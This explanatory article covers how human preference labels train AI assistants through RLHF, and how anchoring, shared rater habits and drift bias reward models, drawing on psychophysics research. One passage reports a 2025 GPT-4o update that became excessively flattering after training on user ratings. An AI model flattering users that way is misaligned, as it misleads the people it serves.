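# Systematic bias in human preference labels used to train AI assistants: anchoring, group norms and drift

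## How human preference labels train an assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Because predicting text is different from helping someone, the model at this stage often ignores requests or makes things up. Developers therefore train it further, partly on people's choices. They show a person two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. The recorded choice is a *preference label*, and the person who makes it is a *rater*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that uses many such labels to change the assistant's behaviour.

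The effect can be large. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used the method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But this test measured raters' preferences, which InstructGPT had been trained to satisfy. If raters share a bias, the training passes it on to the model, and a test of this kind will probably miss it.

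### From one choice to a trained assistant

One of the sample prompts in the InstructGPT work is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Suppose a model writes two replies. Reply A is a plain list of five ideas. Reply B is longer and warmer, and ends with links to career-advice pages. A rater reads both and picks B. The label contains the prompt, the two replies and the choice of B, but not the reason for it. The rater may have liked the ideas, the warmth or just the look of the links.

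Companies collect such choices in different ways. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account from Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had raters chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The rater picked one and the conversation continued, so a typical conversation yielded about four labels. Raters also marked how strongly they preferred the winner, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine replies at once, which is efficient because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise choices. Lambert, in the RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, points out that even the number of points on the scale, or the option of calling a tie, changes the data.

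The labels then train a *reward model*. This is a second model, usually a language model whose last layer (the part that predicts words) has given way to one that puts out a single number, the reply's score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

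If the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, B leads by 1. Since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would pick B. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a lead of 3 gives about 95.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. The rater here chose B, so the penalty is 0.31. If the two scores had been swapped, the penalty would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed B's score up and A's down.

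Only the difference between two replies' scores affects the predicted preference. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift their scores to make replies written by people average zero. The difference reflects how often raters chose each reply. If 75 out of 100 raters pick B, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.1, regardless of why they chose it.

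Bai and colleagues checked the formula against real choices. They sorted pairs of replies by the gap in score and counted how often raters had picked the higher-scoring one. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels, the counts followed the curve very closely. However, a reward model that predicts raters accurately will also predict any habit, good or bad, that all the raters share. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well the predictions carry over to other people by splitting their raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for the raters who had supplied the training labels and 69.6% for those left out. The drop is small, but all five groups were hired through the same process and worked under the same instructions, so the test could hardly expose a habit that the whole team shared.

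In the last step no person is involved. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The assistant writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less so. An assistant that chased the score without limit would end up with replies that score well and please nobody, so the developers hold it close to its starting model by subtracting a charge from the score:

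score − β × log(probability of the reply now / probability under the starting model)

The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a reply ten times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, so the increase is worthwhile only if the reply's score is better by at least that much. The penalty limits how far the assistant can move from its starting point, but it doesn't correct the direction, and training can amplify a bias already in the labels.

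Developers often repeat this loop. Bai and colleagues gave their raters updated models roughly every week for about five weeks, so the replies the raters compared kept changing during labelling.

### Who the raters are

In 2022 the groups of raters were so small that one person's taste could affect thousands of labels. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that compared their judgements with the researchers' own, with a soft pass mark of 75% agreement. Those who passed received written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most of the comparisons. Anthropic's pool was even narrower, with roughly 20 people on Amazon's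 Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, producing about 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep by the quality of their conversations, and later found that raters made the same choice as Anthropic's own staff only about 63% of the time.

Far more people now do this work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read the user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Under one of their guides, an excellent reply shows an understanding of the user's intent, helps accurately, and reads as clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Other material trains them to mark down flattery. A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some OpenAI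 projects had more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the contractors in that report worked for Mercor, which supplies such workers to AI companies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review. The system card (a public technical description) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the work that people on data platforms do for the company.

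Quality control is mostly done by a second tier of contractors, who review the work of the first and look for suspicious signs such as very fast completion. Some raters have lost their jobs for letting an AI do the work. The checks do not catch everything. One contractor who had rated replies for several companies told Cox of sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst reply on purpose.

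Pay for AI training work varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which gives the job board AITraining.jobs' own figures, puts the typical advertised rate for legal, medical and financial work on 4 December 2026 at $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, from IBTimes Australia, reports rates above $50 an hour for some work on ChatGPT. Time limits may affect the labels more than pay does. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client cut the time allowed for each task, and who then got no pay for tasks that ran over. A person in that position has good reason to judge by what shows at a glance, such as length, tone and layout, although the account doesn't measure how far raters do so.

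The written guidelines strongly affect how raters label, and outsiders rarely see them. Lambert names OpenAI's 2022 instructions as one of the first public examples. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater following the instructions correctly could therefore prefer one of two replies in the first phase and the other in the second.

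### Other signals

Raters shape an assistant through more than preference labels. They also write model answers. InstructGPT's starting model learned from such demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts, so raters had already shaped the model that the training penalty keeps the assistant close to. Raters also fill in rubrics. OpenAI's had an overall mark from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply gives harmful advice. For safety ratings, Anthropic's raters tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of each pair, so training treated the other reply as the better one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on how people can teach a learning system, including through corrections and unspoken reactions, and concludes that pairwise comparison is a very limited way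 to do so.

Users also provide preference labels when they give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two replies shown side by side. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs data to the signals used to train an update to GPT-4o. The updated model was so flattering that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early diagnosis that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, and that several changes together had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check.

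Some training signals need no human opinion. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether a reply used only lower-case letters as instructed, and developers can build pairs of better and worse replies from such checks. Biased raters do much less damage where a program can check the answer, but it can't do so for the career question or for most requests for advice, comfort or a well-written paragraph.

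### Random error and shared bias

Raters make mistakes, and what matters for training is whether those mistakes cancel out. *Random error* varies from label to label and averages zero. A tired rater might pick reply A without noticing that it has only four ideas, while another rater errs in the other direction on a different pair. If 100 people label two equally good replies, the share choosing A will typically be within about five percentage points of 50%, and with 10,000 people, within about half a point. In practice, most pairs get a single label, so the reward model averages out the errors across many similar pairs.

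*Shared bias* affects many raters in the same direction, so averaging their labels does not remove it. Bai and colleagues noticed that their raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Suppose two replies are equally good except that reply B contains dead links, and the look of those links raises B's share of the votes from 50% to 60%. The reward model will then learn to score B about 0.4 higher. Ten thousand more labels from similar raters would only make that estimate more precise.

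*Anchoring*, the pull of an earlier value, item or suggestion on a later judgement, is one way a shared bias can arise. If the labelling page opens with "B" already ticked as a suggested answer, a rater who can hardly tell the two replies apart may well leave it ticked.

A *group convention* is a way of judging shared by raters with a common background, training or workplace. Suppose reply A recommends changing jobs outright, while reply B hedges and offers several possibilities. Raters who have learned to reward caution will choose B, but raters from another firm might not. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their own results. They had told raters to reward humility about what the assistant knows, and the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer.

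*Drift* is a change over time in the standard that a rater, or a whole pool of raters, applies to the same material. For example, a rater might pick reply B in March because it seems pleasantly warm, then pick reply A in September because, after months of warm replies, B now seems cloying. Drift affects comparisons when the standard changes more for one quality than for others. A rater who had become equally strict about everything would still pick B, because both scores would fall by the same amount. Bai and colleagues briefly raised the possibility of drift when scores for the same kind of model came out closer together than in an earlier experiment. They thought the main reason was a change in how the models generated text, but allowed that raters used to better models might have come to expect more.

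All of this treats a label as a more or less distorted measurement of a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions involved: that the rater has a preference between the two replies, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. A label favoring reply B may reflect, with slight distortion, a preference that the rater would show again next month. It could also come from a comparison with some remembered idea of a good answer or from a habit picked up at work, or the rater may have had no view and clicked because the form needed an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns all of these into the same kind of score. Whether a consistent tilt in the labels is an error, and what could correct it, depends on what the labels record, which the formula does not establish.

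## The view that labels are noisy readings of stable preferences

On the simplest account, raters usually pick the reply they prefer but sometimes pick the other by mistake. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the usual mathematical form. Each rater attaches a hidden value to each reply, a random amount is added to each value at the moment of choice, and the rater picks the reply with the higher total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the probability of picking B follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A one-point lead for B then gives a 73% chance of picking B, which means that a rater who prefers B would still pick A about one time in four.

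*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how developers with many raters also treat all the labels as samples from a single preference belonging to the whole population, and fit the reward model to that preference.

### The case for averaging

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another well above chance, so people do prefer some replies to others. People also agree with themselves to a fair degree. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

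The standard view leads us to expect roughly this rate of repeated answers. If a rater picks the reply they prefer 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they give the same answer twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. People repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one reply "much better", compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". This also fits the standard view, since random errors are less likely to reverse a choice when the gap in value is wider. The sample is small, though, and after three days people may have remembered some of their answers.

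Asking raters to compare items instead of scoring them avoids differences in how they use the scale. One rater's 60 out of 100 may be another's 80, yet both can say that B beats A. Metz and colleagues expected comparisons of things a person has seen to be the most consistent kind of feedback, and *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) takes a similar view of judging search results. Some of the best-controlled evidence comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, both scored and compared the same 150 works. On a measure of agreement where 1 means identical rankings, comparisons reached 0.795 and scores 0.697. Each expert made many more comparisons than scores, which alone would make the rankings more stable, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalized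 the number of judgements.

For AI replies, the advantage of comparisons over scores may be small or absent. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 raters from a graduate computer science course both compare and score 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, with two raters per pair. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for scores. When they reduced both to which reply won, agreement was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for scores. They found no evidence that comparing is easier. The similar results are plausible because, when one person scores both replies, subtracting one score from the other already cancels that person's strictness, which leaves little for a direct comparison to remove.

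The order of the two replies is an easier bias to handle, because software can shuffle them. If raters favour the reply on the left by half a point of score, and A and B are equally good, A wins 62% of the time on the left and 38% on the right, which averages to 50% when the sides are shuffled. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that if raters make more errors when the better reply is on one particular side, the effect on training is the same as if the error rate were equal on both sides. The proof doesn't measure how strongly people favour one side in practice. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters chose the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%, but they had also given the first replies higher scores when judging each reply alone, so those replies may have been better.

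Reward models can also tolerate many careless labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced some training labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels random, the model's accuracy at ranking the better of two replies higher fell from 84.3% to 80.4% on one benchmark and stayed at about 65% on another. With half random, it was 75.7% and 62.9%. They also tested what they called systematic shift, which moved labels one step up or down a seven-point scale. Accuracy hardly changed even when they moved every label, but each label was as likely to go up as down, so these errors centred on zero. The experiment didn't test errors that push labels one way, such as those from a pool of raters who all favour longer replies.

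### Modelling the raters as well as the replies

Critics object that raters aren't interchangeable, since some are careless and some avoid committing themselves. The best reply is that statisticians can estimate such differences and allow for them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records, even when nobody knows the true answer.

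The method runs in a loop. Start with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. Compare each rater with those answers, and estimate how often the rater gives each label when a particular answer is true. Then use these rates to work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors, and repeat until the estimates settle. Suppose the loop has put two raters at 60% accuracy and a third at 90%. The first two pick A and the third picks B. If A and B were equally likely to be better at the outset, the odds in favour of A are now

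(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25

which is a probability of 20%. The method overrules the majority.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this to preference labels, with "tie" as a third possible answer. They assume that "a latent true preference exists" for every comparison, but treat it as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. In a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the average rater had a reliability of 0.646, where random guessing among the three answers would give 0.33. The method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, against 12% under simple voting, and the researchers left the ties out of training. The resulting assistants mostly improved a little. One model's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while another's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

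Hierarchical models estimate parameters for each rater and for the whole pool at once. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gave each rater a baseline and a stretch factor on a 0–100 scale, and pulled these estimates towards the pool's average, most strongly where a rater's own scores gave little information. This cut the error in predicting 1,394 people's scores by 8.58%. Accuracy at picking the preferred reply of a pair stayed at 68.34%, almost inevitably, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which score is higher. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a quality estimate for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) adds adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics.

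The standard view is more flexible than its critics sometimes allow, but there are things its models can't recover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that if raters belong to hidden types with different preferences, no finite set of pairwise labels can reveal the mix of types. To learn the mix, developers need rankings of three or more replies.

Shared bias is a worse problem, because the Dawid–Skene method measures each rater against the others. Torrance (1994), in a thesis on methods of this kind, found that when some observers' errors depend on one another, the methods underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate those of observers who err independently. If four out of five raters had learned in the same training session to reward hedging, the loop would probably rate those four as reliable and the fifth as careless, and would discount the fifth rater's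 votes. If all five had attended the session, the loop could not detect the habit from their labels. Raj's correction also misses shared bias, because it pulls raters towards the pool's average and leaves any bias in that average unchanged.

### What averaging assumes

Averaging labels recovers the true preference only if the labels measure one stable target, their errors are independent across raters, and those errors average to zero.

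The target can be a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has one, and that training on it can be defensible. The problem arises when the target changes with something the assistant shouldn't learn, such as the order of presentation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) examines one such case, where a rater's choices depend on stress or distress during the work. Raters' states only add random error if they vary independently around the stable target, but a state that persists among many raters and pushes their judgements the same way acts as a shared bias.

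A made-up example shows how the two kinds of error differ. Suppose the true quality of a reply is 60 out of 100, individual scores have a random spread (standard deviation) of 20 points, and all raters share a habit that adds 3 points. The standard error of the average, its typical distance from the value it approaches as more raters are added, is 20 divided by the square root of the number of raters.

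| Raters | Standard error | Shared shift | Where the average will probably fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 59 to 67 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 3 | 62.6 to 63.4 |

Suppose a shared habit shifts every rater's score by 3 points, and individual scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 20 points. For a single rater, the shift is trivial beside the random variation. Averaging over more raters reduces only the random error, which equals the shift at about 44 raters. With 100 raters, the true value is still within the average's margin of error, so nobody would notice the habit. With 10,000, the average is very precise but still 3 points off. The larger the dataset, the larger the share of its remaining error that comes from shared bias.

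Averaging over many raters reduces noise less when their judgements are correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who work under the same conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. These raters give only about as much precision as 48 independent ones. In the example above, the standard error would rise from 0.6 to 2.9, while the shift would stay at 3. The 0.1 is an illustration, as nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who label AI replies.

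### The same errors in a comparison

If two replies have a true score gap of 1, 73% of raters should pick the better one. If random error shifts the gap each rater perceives by +2 or −2, with equal chance, half the raters perceive a gap of 3 and pick the better reply 95% of the time. The other half perceive a gap of −1 and pick it 27% of the time. The average is 61%, so the reward model fits a gap of ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45. This is less than half the true gap, but the better reply is still ahead. Symmetric errors can never push its share below 50%, however large they are.

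If all the raters share a shift of −1.5, they perceive a gap of −0.5, and only 38% pick the better reply. The reward model then learns to score the worse reply higher.

Even random error can do some harm, because it can shrink some gaps more than others. If raters make errors of ±2 when judging warmth and none when judging accuracy, a reward model that learned about each quality from separate pairs would score a true one-point lead in warmth as 0.45, but a 0.6-point lead in accuracy as 0.6. It would then rank the more accurate reply above the warmer one, although the true values put the warmer one ahead.

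### Which anchors cancel out

By the same arithmetic, an anchor adds noise if it varies at random between raters and bias if all raters see the same one. If the labelling page has A already ticked for a random half of raters and B for the rest, the pulls oppose each other and the gap between A and B only shrinks. If B is ticked for everyone, the labels shift towards B. Likewise, if each rater gets the pairs in a different random order, the effect of the previous item varies from person to person. If they all work through the same queue, they all see the same ordinary reply just after the same excellent one, which can bias their labels in the same direction.

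An anchor that only some raters see is an intermediate case. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate its effect by multiplying the share of affected labels by the size of the shift in those labels. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, and the fitted gap shifts by about 0.12. This is small for one pair, but if it recurs across a whole class of prompts, it pushes training consistently in one direction.

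"At random" also has to mean unrelated to the replies themselves. Suppose an AI suggests the label and tends to suggest the longer reply. Its suggestions may be balanced between A and B, but they still bias the labels towards longer replies, and shuffling the sides doesn't remove that bias.

### Where the assumptions are plausible

Ghafouri and colleagues think the standard view is a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that records those views without distorting them. Comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions. For the career question, most raters would notice that a reply is garbled or has four ideas instead of five, and would notice it again a month later. Clear differences are also harder to overturn. The shared shift of −1.5 that reversed a gap of 1 would reduce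 a gap of 3 to 1.5, and 82% of raters would still pick the better reply.

The assumptions look much weaker for judgements of political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice, where raters may mean different things by "helpful" or may be forming their preferences as they label. Ghafouri and colleagues also found, in two datasets, that raters' inconsistencies tended to lean in one direction. If developers drop the close calls, as Anthropic's researchers did with the weakest preferences in 2022, the remaining labels will fit the standard view better. But the close calls include many of the questions of tone and caution on which an assistant most needs guidance.

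Asking raters to label the same pairs twice is a good way to measure random error, but it won't reveal a habit they bring to both sessions. Metz and colleagues say that detecting such a habit requires reference items with known right answers, and for most requests for advice or comfort there aren't any.

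## The view that raters judge against a remembered standard

On this view, a rater decides how good a reply is by comparing it with a remembered idea of what such replies are usually like. This *stored standard* builds up from the items the rater has already judged and from the judgements of people around them. A rater who picks the same reply on two occasions may therefore have a settled preference for it, or may have applied the same standard both times. Two raters with the same tastes could disagree about a pair because they had previously judged different items, while raters with the same history would lean the same way.

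Most of the evidence comes from psychophysics, which studies how people's reports relate to measurable quantities such as the frequency of a tone or the length of a line. Experimenters can check these quantities with instruments, so they know the right answer and can see which way people go wrong. No instrument can measure the quality of a reply to someone who has lost enthusiasm for their career. The laboratory work can show how remembered standards behave, but not how much they matter for preference labels.

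### Judging one thing at a time

People can judge whether a line is long or a tone is high without anything to compare it with. *The Use of an Implicit Standard in Measuring Discrimination Thresholds* (Morgan, Watamaniuk and McKee, 2000) tested how precise such judgments are. In one version of the task, observers saw a standard gap between two lines on every trial and compared another gap with it. In the other, they saw a single gap and judged it against the average of the set. Their precision was nearly identical, with or without feedback. A statistical model of the errors suggested that observers made their own standard by averaging over the last 10 to 20 trials. The researchers add that the items must cover a small range and the observer needs some practice.

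People can remember a standard so well that they stop comparing the items in front of them. *How does the human visual system compare the speeds of spatially separated objects?* explains that if the reference item is the same on every trial, a trained observer may do better by attending to only one of the two items and judging it against an internal template. The experimenters varied the reference speed from trial to trial to make observers compare the two items.

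Hachen, Reinartz and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of history-dependent perceptual judgment*, worked out how a standard moves. They trained rats to judge single vibrations of their whiskers as strong or weak, over roughly 15,000 trials per rat. After a strong vibration, the rats were more likely to call the next one weak, and after a weak one, strong. The effect faded over about six trials. A simple rule reproduces it, in which the dividing line between "strong" and "weak" is a running average:

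new criterion = w × old criterion + (1 − w) × last item

Suppose w is 0.8, the criterion is 50 and the last vibration was 90. The criterion moves to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90, or 58, so a vibration of 55, which would have counted as strong before, now counts as weak. Eight people who felt vibrations on a fingertip showed the same contrast with the previous item. They also tended to repeat their previous answer, which the rats hardly did. In both species the contrast grew with the pause between trials, so the criterion seems to keep moving after the item ends.

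In one of the rat experiments, the researchers moved the boundary at which the reward switched from "weak" to "strong" but kept the mix of vibrations the same, and the rats' criterion didn't move. It moved when the researchers also changed the mix. Only two rats took part in each version, and rats, unlike raters, can't be given written instructions. But if people behave at all like this, a labelling company's written definition of "appropriately warm" may influence raters less than the warmth of the replies they see all day.

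Feedback can move a criterion too. In *Decision Criterion Dynamics in Animals Performing an Auditory Detection Task* (Mill, Alves-Pinto and Sumner, 2014), ferrets reported whether a tone was present in noise. After reporting a tone that wasn't there, a ferret was more likely to answer "no" on the next trial, and after missing a tone it was more likely to answer "yes". The criterion then returned quickly towards a resting value. Hachen and colleagues' rats also began each session with no visible trace of the previous day's standard, and needed about 30 trials to adapt. These standards are short-lived, which is reassuring for labelling that lasts months, but experiments on social influence are less reassuring.

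García-Pérez (2014), in *Does time ever fly or slow down?*, raises a serious objection to reading too much into single-item judgements. He analysed experiments in which people judge how long something lasted. He agrees that a person judging one item needs an internal standard, but shows that the resulting data don't separate how long the item seemed from where the person drew the line between answers. Similarly, if a rater gives a reply 5 out of 7 in March and 4 in September, the reply may have come to seem worse, or the rater may now ask more of a 5, and we can't tell which from the marks alone. According to García-Pérez, comparing two items directly can separate these effects, which favours pairwise labels. However, the standard still plays a part in the comparison.

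### How a remembered item slides towards the average

When people compare two things seen one after the other, their memory of the first shifts towards the average of earlier items, so they remember small items as larger than they were and large ones as smaller. Psychologists call this *contraction bias*.

The clearest demonstration uses pairs of tones. In *How Recent History Affects Perception*, Raviv, Ahissar and Loewenstein (2012) played 132 people two very short tones about a second apart and asked which was higher. Each person did two blocks of 80 trials and saw a smiling or sad face after every answer. The tones varied around a middle value of 1,000 hertz.

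When both tones were low, people got 88% of trials right if the first tone was the higher of the two, but only 63% if it was the lower. The first tone had drifted upwards in memory, which made the difference seem larger when it was the higher tone and smaller when it was the lower. With two high tones the pattern reversed: people got 88% right if the second was higher and 62% if the first was. At the most extreme, the same physical difference between tones gave 92% correct answers in one part of the range and 51%, about chance, in another. A general preference for answering "first" or "second" can't explain this, because the bias changes direction between low and high tones. A similar effect occurs with vibrations. In *Diverse perceptual biases emerge from Hebbian plasticity in a recurrent neural network model*, 16 people compared vibrations of strength 80 and 105. They were right 90% of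 the time when the weaker one came first and 69% when the stronger one did.

Raviv and colleagues explain their results with a memory that consists of a single number. When the first item arrives, the listener updates the memory:

new memory = w × old memory + (1 − w) × (first item + noise)

The noise stands for imprecise hearing and storage. The listener then compares the second item with the new memory instead of with the first item.

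Suppose the weights are equal, so w is 0.5, and there is no noise. The old memory is 70, left over from a run of high items. The first item is 50, so the new memory is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60. The second item is 55, which is higher than the first item but lower than the memory of it, so the listener wrongly answers that the first was higher. The 60 then becomes the old memory for the next trial. With these weights, an item's influence halves with each new trial, so the current first item makes up half of the memory and the one from five trials ago makes up 1/64.

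This rule fitted the answers about as well as a more elaborate theory in which listeners know the whole range of tones in the experiment and combine that knowledge optimally with what they hear. The elaborate theory did slightly better in 55% of blocks, a difference that could easily be chance. But it predicts that all past trials count equally, when in fact the latest ones counted most.

In a second experiment by Raviv and colleagues, 60 new listeners kept showing the bias even when it hurt them. Some blocks consisted mostly of trials where contraction leads to the wrong answer, and a sad face followed each mistake. To answer reliably in those blocks, listeners needed a difference of about 14% between the tones, compared with 4% in blocks where contraction helped. According to the model, ignoring the past would have cut the 14% to about 9%. Eighty trials with immediate feedback were not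 enough for people to learn to do this, and raters who compare AI replies usually get no such feedback.

This habit may still be sensible. Ashourian and Loewenstein (2011), in *Bayesian Inference Underlies the Contraction Bias in Delayed Comparison Tasks*, argue that someone with a blurry memory of an item does well to adjust their estimate towards what such items are usually like. An antique dealer who vaguely remembers an unusually high price is probably right to suspect that the true price was a little lower. The adjustment causes a problem only when the person compares the remembered item with a new one, which they have not adjusted in the same way.

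### The same bias can favour either position

The tone experiments suggest that the direction of an order effect depends on the other items in the queue, although labelling companies often think of it as a fixed preference for the left-hand or first reply. In *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*, Raviv, Lieder and colleagues (2014) compared two common designs that both use a reference tone of 1,000 hertz. When the other tone could be higher or lower than the reference, listeners were right 84% of the time with the reference first and 76% with it second. When the reference was always the lower tone, they were right 76% of the time with it first and 84% with it second.

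Contraction, the shift of a remembered tone towards the average of past tones, accounts for both results. When the other tones fall evenly on either side of the reference, that average equals the reference. The memory of a reference heard first therefore stays accurate, while the memory of any other tone heard first shifts towards the reference, making the two harder to tell apart. When the other tones are always higher, the average is above the reference, so the memory of a reference heard first shifts up towards the tone it is compared with.

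Researchers disagree about why remembered items seem to slide toward the average. *The influence of prior experience and expected timing on vibrotactile discrimination* (2013) reports no direct evidence that the memory itself changes, and suggests that people may sometimes use the average as a stand-in when they remember the first item poorly. *Prior and Present Evidence* proposes that people blend the memory with their best guess, for instance in a ratio of 60 to 40, without the memory drifting. In *Unifying network model links recency and central tendency biases in working memory*, Boboeva, Pezzotta and colleagues (2024) model two connected brain networks in which the memory of the current item is usually accurate but is occasionally replaced by an item from a recent trial. Because the replacements come from the whole range of past items, the errors average out to look like a pull to the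 middle. They report that their new experiments on people fit this model better than the optimal-combination theory.

Blending would make every comparison in a pool of raters slightly wrong, while intrusions would make a few badly wrong. The two could look identical when averaged over thousands of labels, but an individual rater's mistakes would look quite different. A developer trying to find unreliable labels by asking raters how sure they were might succeed in one case and fail in the other.

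### The last item, the typical item and the whole set

A standard could reflect the last item a person saw, everything they have seen so far, or both. The two influences are easy to confuse because an item well above average probably follows a lower one, so an analysis that looks only for a pull towards the previous item will pick up some of the pull towards the average. Saarela, Niemi and Olkkonen (2023), in *Independent short- and long-term dependencies in perception*, measured both together. Twelve people judged which of two coloured discs was bluer, and another twelve judged which of two lines was longer. For colour, both pulls appeared and were at least partly separate. For line length, the pull towards the overall average appeared only when the items came at a slower pace.

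The item just before the current one had the largest effect, which vanished within four to six trials. The number of items in between mattered more than the time that had passed. People who judged less precisely showed more bias. If raters resemble these participants, the bias should be largest when two replies are hard to tell apart, which is also when a small bias is enough to change the rater's choice.

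Earlier items can also affect judgements of quality, where there is no frequency or length to get wrong. *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments* (2019) reports an experiment in which each participant rated the attractiveness of 40 paintings, each shown 20 times in random order. Ratings leaned towards the attractiveness of the previous painting, so an ordinary landscape was rated higher after a beautiful one. The rats judging vibrations showed the opposite effect, which is also what a moving criterion predicts, since a beautiful painting should raise the standard for the next. The evidence that earlier items influence judgements is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the direction of that influence, so we can't assume that a superb reply makes the next one look worse.

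Harry Helson, an American psychologist, proposed a general theory of such effects in the 1940s. He held that people judge everything by its distance from an *adaptation level*, the value that feels neutral to them. A 300-gram weight feels heavy to someone who has been lifting 100-gram weights and light to someone who has been lifting kilogram weights. The adaptation level is a weighted average of the items being judged, the background they appear against and the person's past experience. Helson averaged logarithms, which suits quantities that people perceive in ratios.

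Åke Hellström, a Swedish psychologist, brought a related idea to comparisons. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, describe his model, in which a person compares two blends, each made of an item and an internal reference level:

felt difference = [s₁ × first + (1 − s₁) × reference] − [s₂ × second + (1 − s₂) × reference]

The weights s₁ and s₂ measure how much each item itself counts. The reference affects the comparison only if they differ. Suppose s₁ is 0.6, s₂ is 0.8 and the reference level is 30. Two equally attractive items of 60 become 48 and 54, and the person prefers the second. Two equally unattractive items of 10 become 18 and 14, and the person prefers the first.

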